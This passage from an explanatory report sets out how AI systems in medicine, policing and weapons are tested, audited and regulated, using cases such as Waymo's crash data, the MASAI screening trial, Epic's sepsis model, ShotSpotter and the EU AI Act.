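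The results apply to ordinary streets in five areas with little snow. Waymo leaves out motorways because its cars haven't driven far enough on them. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the data doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The data also combines every version of Waymo's software. If a new version had three times the usual rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, it would add about 13 crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

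Nearly all of this evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads, so it couldn't have guided the decision to start carrying them. It was also unusually easy to collect, because a crash leaves a damaged car and often an injured person who reports it.

### When clean results mislead

The rule of three applies only if the test cases are new to the model, independent of each other and similar to the cases it handles in use, and if the model stays the same. If any of these conditions is not met, 30,000 correct answers may support a much weaker claim.

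Test cases sometimes leak into a model's training data, and the model can then reproduce memorized answers. If 10,000 of the hospital's 30,000 recordings had leaked, only the other 20,000 would count, and the limit would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,700. A hospital without access to the training data can't check for leaks, but it can test with its own recordings, made after the vendor finished training. It also needs new recordings for later tests, because if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same test, the result shows mainly that they have fixed the errors in that test.

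Trials are dependent if a failure in one makes a failure in another more likely. Suppose the 30,000 doses came from 300 doctors, each of whom dictated 100. Software that misunderstands one doctor's accent will probably get many of her doses wrong, so the last 99 add less information than the first. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

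where *m* is the number of cases per doctor and *r* is the correlation between results for the same doctor. If *r* is 0.1, the 30,000 doses are worth about 2,750 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1 in 900. The hospital would learn more from 3,000 doctors who dictated ten doses each.

Distribution shift can do even more damage. Suppose the software never gets an adult's dose wrong but makes a mistake in 1 in 100 doses for children, and only 30 of the 30,000 test doses were for children. The software has a 74% chance of passing the test without an error. If the hospital then installs it in a children's ward, the error rate there will be 100 times the limit that the test seemed to establish. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, software's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and engineers have no general way to convert a result from one environment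 to another.

An update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, which may be far worse. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. If a vendor retrained its language model every month, the hospital would need another 500 hours of a pharmacist's time each month. It could use a smaller test to look for large changes, but 3,000 doses without a failure would support an upper limit of only 1 in 1,000 on the new version's failure rate.

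### Models, users and outcomes

Testers can examine a model alone, the model together with its users, or what happens to the patients, suspects or civilians whom the decision affects. A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared how language models performed alone with how members of the public performed when using them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

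| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Participants often left out important symptoms when describing the problem, and some gave a wrong final answer even though the model had mentioned the right condition. A test that gives the model the full description and grades its reply would miss both problems.

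All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so these percentages don't estimate how a 2026 model would perform. A higher score for a new model tested without users wouldn't show how well it works with them, since the models in this study already scored close to 95% at naming conditions when tested that way. The participants were not ill, so the experiment can't show whether using a chatbot makes patients healthier or sicker.

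The Swedish MASAI trial measured outcomes for patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

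The trial's main question was how many women would have an interval cancer, one found between screenings. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

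The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the result just met that standard. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and they called back about the same share of healthy women in both groups.

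This is better evidence for a hospital than a study that only runs software on stored images, such as the Norwegian one, because it includes what radiologists did with the scores and the cancers that everyone missed. It still can't show whether fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

MASAI's results are compatible with the chatbot study's because the users and tasks differed. Transpara's users were trained radiologists who could see the image and received the score automatically, while members of the public had to work out what to tell a chatbot and which parts of its answer to believe. MASAI's results therefore support a particular way of using AI in screening, and a hospital that let the software discard low-risk images unread couldn't rely on them.

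Measuring outcomes also takes time. The version of Transpara in the trial was about five years old when the final results came out. A hospital that required this evidence for every update would never install a current version, and one that accepted updates without any new test would be relying on results for different software.

### A worked safety case

No single test can show whether a system is safe enough, so engineers often combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo prepares one before it releases a new configuration of its driving system. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets criteria for accepting each risk and checks the evidence against those criteria.

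A safety case for the hospital's software might look like this:

- **Claim:** In adult clinics, fewer than 1 in 10,000 doses will be wrong when the patient receives the drug.
- **Argument:** A wrong dose reaches a patient only if the software writes it down and the pharmacist then misses it.
  - **Claim A:** The software gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 doses wrong. **Evidence:** It made no errors in 3,000 doses from the clinics' own recordings.
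  - **Claim B:** Pharmacists miss fewer than 1 in 10 wrong doses. **Evidence:** They caught all 30 errors that the hospital planted.
  - **Claim C:** Claims A and B will remain true. **Evidence:** The contract forbids updates until the hospital has repeated both tests.

Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10 gives 1 in 10,000. The hospital has reached that figure with 3,030 test cases instead of 30,000.

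Multiplying the two rates is the weak point of the argument, because it assumes that pharmacists miss the software's real errors no more often than the planted ones. If the hospital planted absurd doses but the software tends to write plausible wrong doses, pharmacists might miss half of its errors, and the combined rate would be 1 in 2,000. The pharmacists may also have looked harder because they knew about the test. Each of the first two claims has only 95% confidence, so the hospital can guarantee only about 90% confidence that both are right. Writing the argument down makes these assumptions easier to find and dispute, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a folder of test results.

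The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that this invites confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what supports a belief and overlooking what contradicts it. One example is the Nimrod, an aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

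It is better to have other people try to prove the opposite claim. At the hospital, they might search for accents, drugs and background noises that make the software write a wrong dose, and plant plausible errors. If a serious attempt fails, that supports the original claim much better than another thousand routine recordings would. The critics need enough time and access to succeed, and a hospital may not want to give them either if its managers have already announced the launch date.

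### Engineering standards in 2026

Some standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices now deal specifically with machine learning. Most are voluntary, but regulators often accept compliance with them as evidence that a product meets legal requirements.

| | General standards | Documents on machine learning or autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars** | ISO 26262 covers malfunctions; ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles; UL 4600 calls for a safety case for driverless ones |
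| **Aircraft** | DO-178C covers software | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 |
| **Medical devices** | ISO 14971 covers risk management; IEC 62304 covers software development | The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on planned updates to AI devices in 2024 |

ISO 21448 is especially relevant to machine learning, because a camera system can mistake a white lorry for the sky without a broken part or programming error. Aviation has had more difficulty because, under DO-178C, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and the millions of numbers in a trained model don't correspond to individual requirements. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have therefore been working on a separate standard for machine learning in aircraft.

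Following a standard doesn't establish a failure rate. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronic systems, recommends stricter methods as the danger increases. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini criticised engineers using IEC 61508 for still not agreeing on what reliability they could claim for a system built by the recommended methods. Good methods make faults less likely, but a buyer who sees only a certificate can't tell by how much.

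The American guidance on medical devices partly addresses the problem of updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results it will require. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The regulator does not have to review every version, but this works only if the planned tests would detect a version that had become worse. Repeating the same 3,000 adult doses after every update, for example, would not show how the software handles children's doses.

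## Auditing systems in use

Once software is in use, somebody also has to check how it performs and how people use it with real patients, suspects or targets. An audit is such a check, made by someone who does not run the system or against records that its operators do not control.

Developers usually test a system before selling it, on cases they chose. After installation, the operator carries out routine monitoring, often by watching figures the system already produces, such as the number of alerts per day. Monitoring is a good way to notice changes. If alerts double overnight, an update or a faulty sensor may be the cause. But if software has missed two-thirds of sick patients since its first day, the number of alerts will look normal.

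### What auditors need on record

| Record of each case | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Input, such as a recording or image | Whether the model misread it or it was already wrong |
| Output, with its score and the threshold | What the user saw, and whether another threshold would have changed it |
| Model version | Whether the error came from software still in use |
| Human decision, with its time and reasons | Whether a reviewer had a chance to catch the error |
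| Eventual truth | Whether the output was right |

The facts that show whether the system was right are usually the hardest to get, because they are often in another organization's files, such as a cancer registry or an employer's time sheets. Auditors also need records of cases in which the system raised no alert, which operators have little reason to keep because nothing seems to have happened.

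### Why alerts don't reveal misses

The sepsis warning system from Epic, an electronic health records company, shows what auditors miss if they look only at alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's model to predict it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The table is calculated from the rates in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, and its counts are rounded.

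| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,100 | 6,940 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,800 | 31,510 |
| Total | 2,550 | 35,900 | 38,450 |

Staff who followed up every alert would learn only what is in the first row, which gives a precision of 12% (840 of 6,940 alerts). They could not tell that the software had missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,710 of 2,550), because the first row would be the same if it had missed none.

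The second row also shows that doctors could learn very little from the absence of an alert. About 95% of the stays without an alert involved no sepsis, but so did 93% of all stays.

### How many unflagged cases to check

The Michigan researchers could fill in the second row because they used patients' records to establish who had developed sepsis. Where this would take too much work, auditors can check a random sample of the unflagged cases. If one unflagged case in 500 is a miss, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

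1 − (499/500)ⁿ.

| Unflagged cases checked | Chance of finding a miss | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 500 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,497 | 95% | 3 |
| 2,301 | 99% | 4.6 |

If a system misses one case in 500, an auditor who checks 500 cases has a 37% chance of finding no misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she has to check 1,497 cases, about three times as many (the rule of three). At ten minutes per case, this takes about 250 hours.

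Finding a miss is much easier than measuring how often misses happen. If the 1,497 cases contained three misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 170. Estimating a rate of 1 in 500 to within a fifth would take about 48,000 cases. A much smaller sample can expose software that misses patients often. Among the stays that Epic's model did not flag, one in 18 involved a patient it had missed, so a random sample of 54 of those records would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such patient.

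Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where they expect most of the misses. Suppose 10,000 unflagged cases include 20 misses, 16 of them among the 1,000 cases with the highest scores. A random sample of 1,000 would find two on average. If auditors instead check 500 of the 1,000 high scorers and 500 of the other 9,000, they will find about eight. They then count each miss from the first group twice and each from the second 18 times, to correct for the uneven sampling. Skipping the second group would leave out the misses about which the software was most confident.

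Sampling doesn't work for live face recognition, because nobody knows which of a million unflagged passers-by were on the watchlist. Police could instead add officers' photographs to the watchlist and have those officers walk past the cameras during normal operations, much as volunteers did in the British tests.

### Epic's reply and what followed

Epic's own documents and other studies involving the company had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, but in Michigan it did so 63% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that only 7% of the sepsis patients had both been flagged by the model and not received timely antibiotics. This figure is probably the most useful one for a hospital, because hospitals buy the software to find patients their doctors would otherwise treat too late.

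Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the study because the researchers had, in the company's view, ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A different threshold would have changed the figures in the table, but the researchers used the one that Michigan's hospitals had adopted, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases of sepsis.

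Epic and the researchers also used different methods to determine which patients had sepsis, and Epic relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its billing-code definition of sepsis too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

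The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 error rates therefore don't apply to the current version. A 2024 study in *NEJM AI*, also from Michigan, found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A warning can look accurate if doctors have already started ordering tests and treatment, because the software can use those orders in its prediction.

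### Gunshots that nobody could confirm

Sometimes even a thorough investigation doesn't establish whether an alert was right. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert police. In *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, reported that only 13% of alerts were confirmed as shootings. In the months his auditors reviewed, the unconfirmed share ranged from 80% to 92%.

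Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender office, got a similar result from police data for 2015 to 2024, with 16.57% of alerts confirmed. This makes an arithmetic mistake by the auditors unlikely. But both calculations rely on what officers recorded after each search, so the second isn't independent evidence of what happened on the street.

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) replied that police confirm a shooting only if they find evidence such as shell casings, damage, video, a witness or a victim, according to FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*. A real shooting can go unconfirmed if the gunman hits nothing and picks up his casings, so the 13% is a minimum for precision. If officers found evidence at half of all real shootings, the true precision would be 26%, and if they found it at a quarter, 52%. Auditors could narrow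 this range by checking how often officers find other evidence when video shows gunfire.

SoundThinking called the audit "gravely misinformed". It later sent a 47-page response that drew on other studies and testimonials from police and officials, according to TipRanks' *SoundThinking calls conclusions in NYC Comptroller audit report misleading*. The company contends that the auditors used the wrong measures, Smart Cities Dive reports. The police likewise reject confirmed shootings as a measure and say that ShotSpotter gets officers to victims faster than emergency calls alone. Faster arrival would be a good reason to accept many false alarms, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* notes that the police had not compared response times for alerts and calls.

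*Audit Glance NYPD Shotspotter*, by the New York City Comptroller, criticised parts of the programme but found that police oversight was adequate and that the sensors were in areas with many shootings. The problem was partly the performance standard, which encouraged the company to report loud noises that might not be gunfire. The contract had no penalty for false positives, so the company had an incentive to lower its threshold for reporting gunfire.

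An audit of alerts also can't show how many shootings the microphones missed. To find those, auditors would have to start from another source, such as hospital records of gunshot wounds, and check whether each shooting triggered an alert. The comparison would still omit shootings without a victim.

The auditors recommended that the city not renew the contract in December 2024 without reviewing performance more thoroughly. The police later signed a renewal anyway. According to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller refused to register a further extension because it broke the city's procurement rules. Even when an audit can show that a contract is a poor deal, the agency that signed it may still decide how to respond.

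### Injuries during sinus surgery

Incident reports are weaker evidence than an audit because they cover only the cases that somebody chose or had to report. In 2026, Reuters investigated reports about medical devices that use AI, including the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to the Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* in Tuoi Tre News.

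Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* summarises allegations that at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients have sued, blaming the software for strokes and surgical errors. According to Gizmodo's *The Last Person You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot*, one of them alleges that the maker lowered its safety standard to "80% accuracy" to get the product to market faster. Courts would have to establish what the 80% referred to.

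Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It says no credible evidence shows that the AI caused any injury. The company is right that a single report can't prove the AI caused an injury, because sinus surgery is close to the eyes, the brain and major arteries, and surgeons sometimes injured patients there long before they had AI.

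The increase from eight reports to 100 doesn't prove the case either. If surgeons had used the device in 1,000 operations before the change and 12,500 after it, the rate would be 0.8% in both periods. The second period was also longer, and surgeons may have become more willing to report problems once lawyers and journalists took an interest. But these are only possible explanations, and such a large increase is a good reason to investigate.

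To find the cause, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version and the injury rate in similar operations without the software. For individual injuries, they could compare the position the software displayed with the position of the wound on a later scan. A difference of a centimetre would be much stronger evidence against the software than another 100 reports.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports about AI devices, of which at least 115 (about 8%) mentioned software or algorithms. It's unclear how many of the others also involved a software error that the person writing the report hadn't recognised. Gadget Review's *AI Enters the Operating Room* says Medtronic's heart monitoring AI allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats in 16 cases, but the company contests most of these and says no patient was harmed. The article also describes an allegation that Samsung's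 ultrasound software confused parts of a fetus's body. Samsung says the software has no safety problem.

### Who has a reason not to report

Calculating an error rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of uses. Hospitals and police forces may know how often they used a system, while the manufacturer or a newspaper may know about the failures, and nobody combines the two.

Many of the people who know about a failure have a reason to keep it quiet. A surgeon may fear a lawsuit, a hospital bad publicity, and a manufacturer lost sales. A detective who reports a wrong match may undermine his own case. Patients and suspects have more reason to complain, but they often don't know that software was involved.

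Reporting rules try to overcome this reluctance. Voluntary databases can accept any report, including near misses that no law covers. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news coverage and public submissions. It is useful for learning what can go wrong but can't show how often, because a wrongful arrest that reaches the newspapers is more likely to appear in it than one that doesn't. Voluntary reporting works better if people aren't punished for it. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

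Mandatory reporting should give a more complete count of serious incidents than voluntary reporting. Under FDA rules, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions that involve their devices, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report, so the FDA's database contains both mandatory and voluntary reports. It doesn't record how many times doctors used each device, and a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

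A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. If hospitals reported 10% of injuries when reporting was voluntary and 80% after it became compulsory, the count would rise eightfold even if the number of injuries stayed the same. American regulators require driverless car companies to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. No comparable count of uses exists for face searches or AI-drafted clinical notes.

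### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification (such as searching for a person by face), several other police tools and AI in many medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for face recognition and police tools, and until August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not govern a European army's version of Maven.

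The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a minimum. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. This duty alone would probably not have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, because the company already had favourable accuracy figures from other hospitals. The duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout a product's life is a better safeguard, but it would reveal sepsis cases the model missed only if hospitals checked some patients without alerts and sent the results to the developer.

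The Act also requires human oversight by people who have the competence, training and authority to do the job and can override or stop the system. Developers must design systems so that these people can stay aware of automation bias. A school principal who acted on a cancelled gun alert would have benefited from training about this bias. But the Act does not set a minimum time for each review, so an agency could give a competent officer 400 alerts a day to review.

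For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This would catch some obvious errors, such as a careless click or a match between people with clearly different features, but it is less effective against close lookalikes. If each reviewer would accept 80% of innocent lookalikes and their judgements were independent, both would accept 64%. But both reviewers see the same two photographs, so the real figure would probably be closer to 80%.

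EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A separate provision on searches of recorded images forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the software's output.

The record-keeping duties, like many audits, don't fully cover misses. Logs of a biometric system must include the times of use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input for searches that led to a match. They don't have to include the input for searches that found nobody, so auditors may be unable to count misses. Developers and users must normally keep the logs for at least six months. But interval cancers can take two years to appear, and in Florida a judge signed the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest more than six months after the face search. If police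 there had kept their logs for only six months, they could have deleted the evidence before Dillon knew he needed it.

Developers will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of fundamental rights as well as injuries, so a wrongful arrest could qualify. But a developer can report a wrongful arrest only if it learns of it, perhaps from the police force that made the mistake.

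### American rules on arrests after a face match

Several American rules forbid police from relying only on a face match. Washington State doesn't allow a match to be the sole basis for probable cause, and Maryland requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. Such rules would have prevented the arrest in Florence, Kentucky, if police had only the match, as the plaintiff says.

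Rules against arrests based only on a face recognition match might not prevent an arrest like Jalil Richardson's, where two witnesses picked the software's candidate from photo line-ups. Police could argue that the match was not their only evidence. Maryland's requirement for independent evidence is better because a defence lawyer can argue that a line-up based on the match is not independent. Detroit directly addresses the error by banning arrests based on such line-ups. In the 2024 settlement that introduced the ban, Detroit police also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit can find mistakes that nobody had publicised if the auditors look for independent evidence such as work records.

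The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies handle immigration and border enforcement, has a similar rule forbidding arrests, searches and seizures based solely on AI outputs. But a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans, if the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons.

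The revision also states that using AI for translation or transcription does not count as relying solely on its output. The rule may therefore not apply if software adds a threat to the transcript of a phone call and an agent arrests the speaker because of it. The revision treats transcription as a support function, but Whisper has invented sentences in transcripts, which can then become false evidence. California's requirement to keep the first machine draft of a police report and a trail back to the footage is better suited to that error, but it works only if someone compares the draft with the footage.

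### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, although software may help find and rank them.

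Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. Both must also pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to deceive them. After a weapon enters service, the military must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require new tests. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive autonomous weapons don't need this approval.

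These duties could catch distribution shift, for example by requiring new tests when the army moves a drone from a desert to a snowy forest.

The directive would probably not have caught the error in Minab. It doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, and planners used Maven to prepare a list of targets for people to approve. The directive is also meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The commanders intended to hit that building but were wrong about what it was, and it's debatable whether the definition covers such a mistake.

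CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should explicitly include software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the decision to attack increasingly takes place there. This would close an important gap as that software becomes more independent. But the proposed definition covers only systems that can attack without further human intervention, so it would exclude a program that recommends an outdated target to a hurried human reviewer. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues more modestly for clearer definitions, because people often confuse the existing categories.

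The 2023 text may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July.

Someone also has to carry out written duties. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across all the Pentagon's AI projects, and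 some of the ten were at an early stage.

The principles come from a 2021 memo, which is not a binding department instruction, according to the director of the GAO review. The office that promotes them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 measures in the department's plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the staff shortage, but officials had told its auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.
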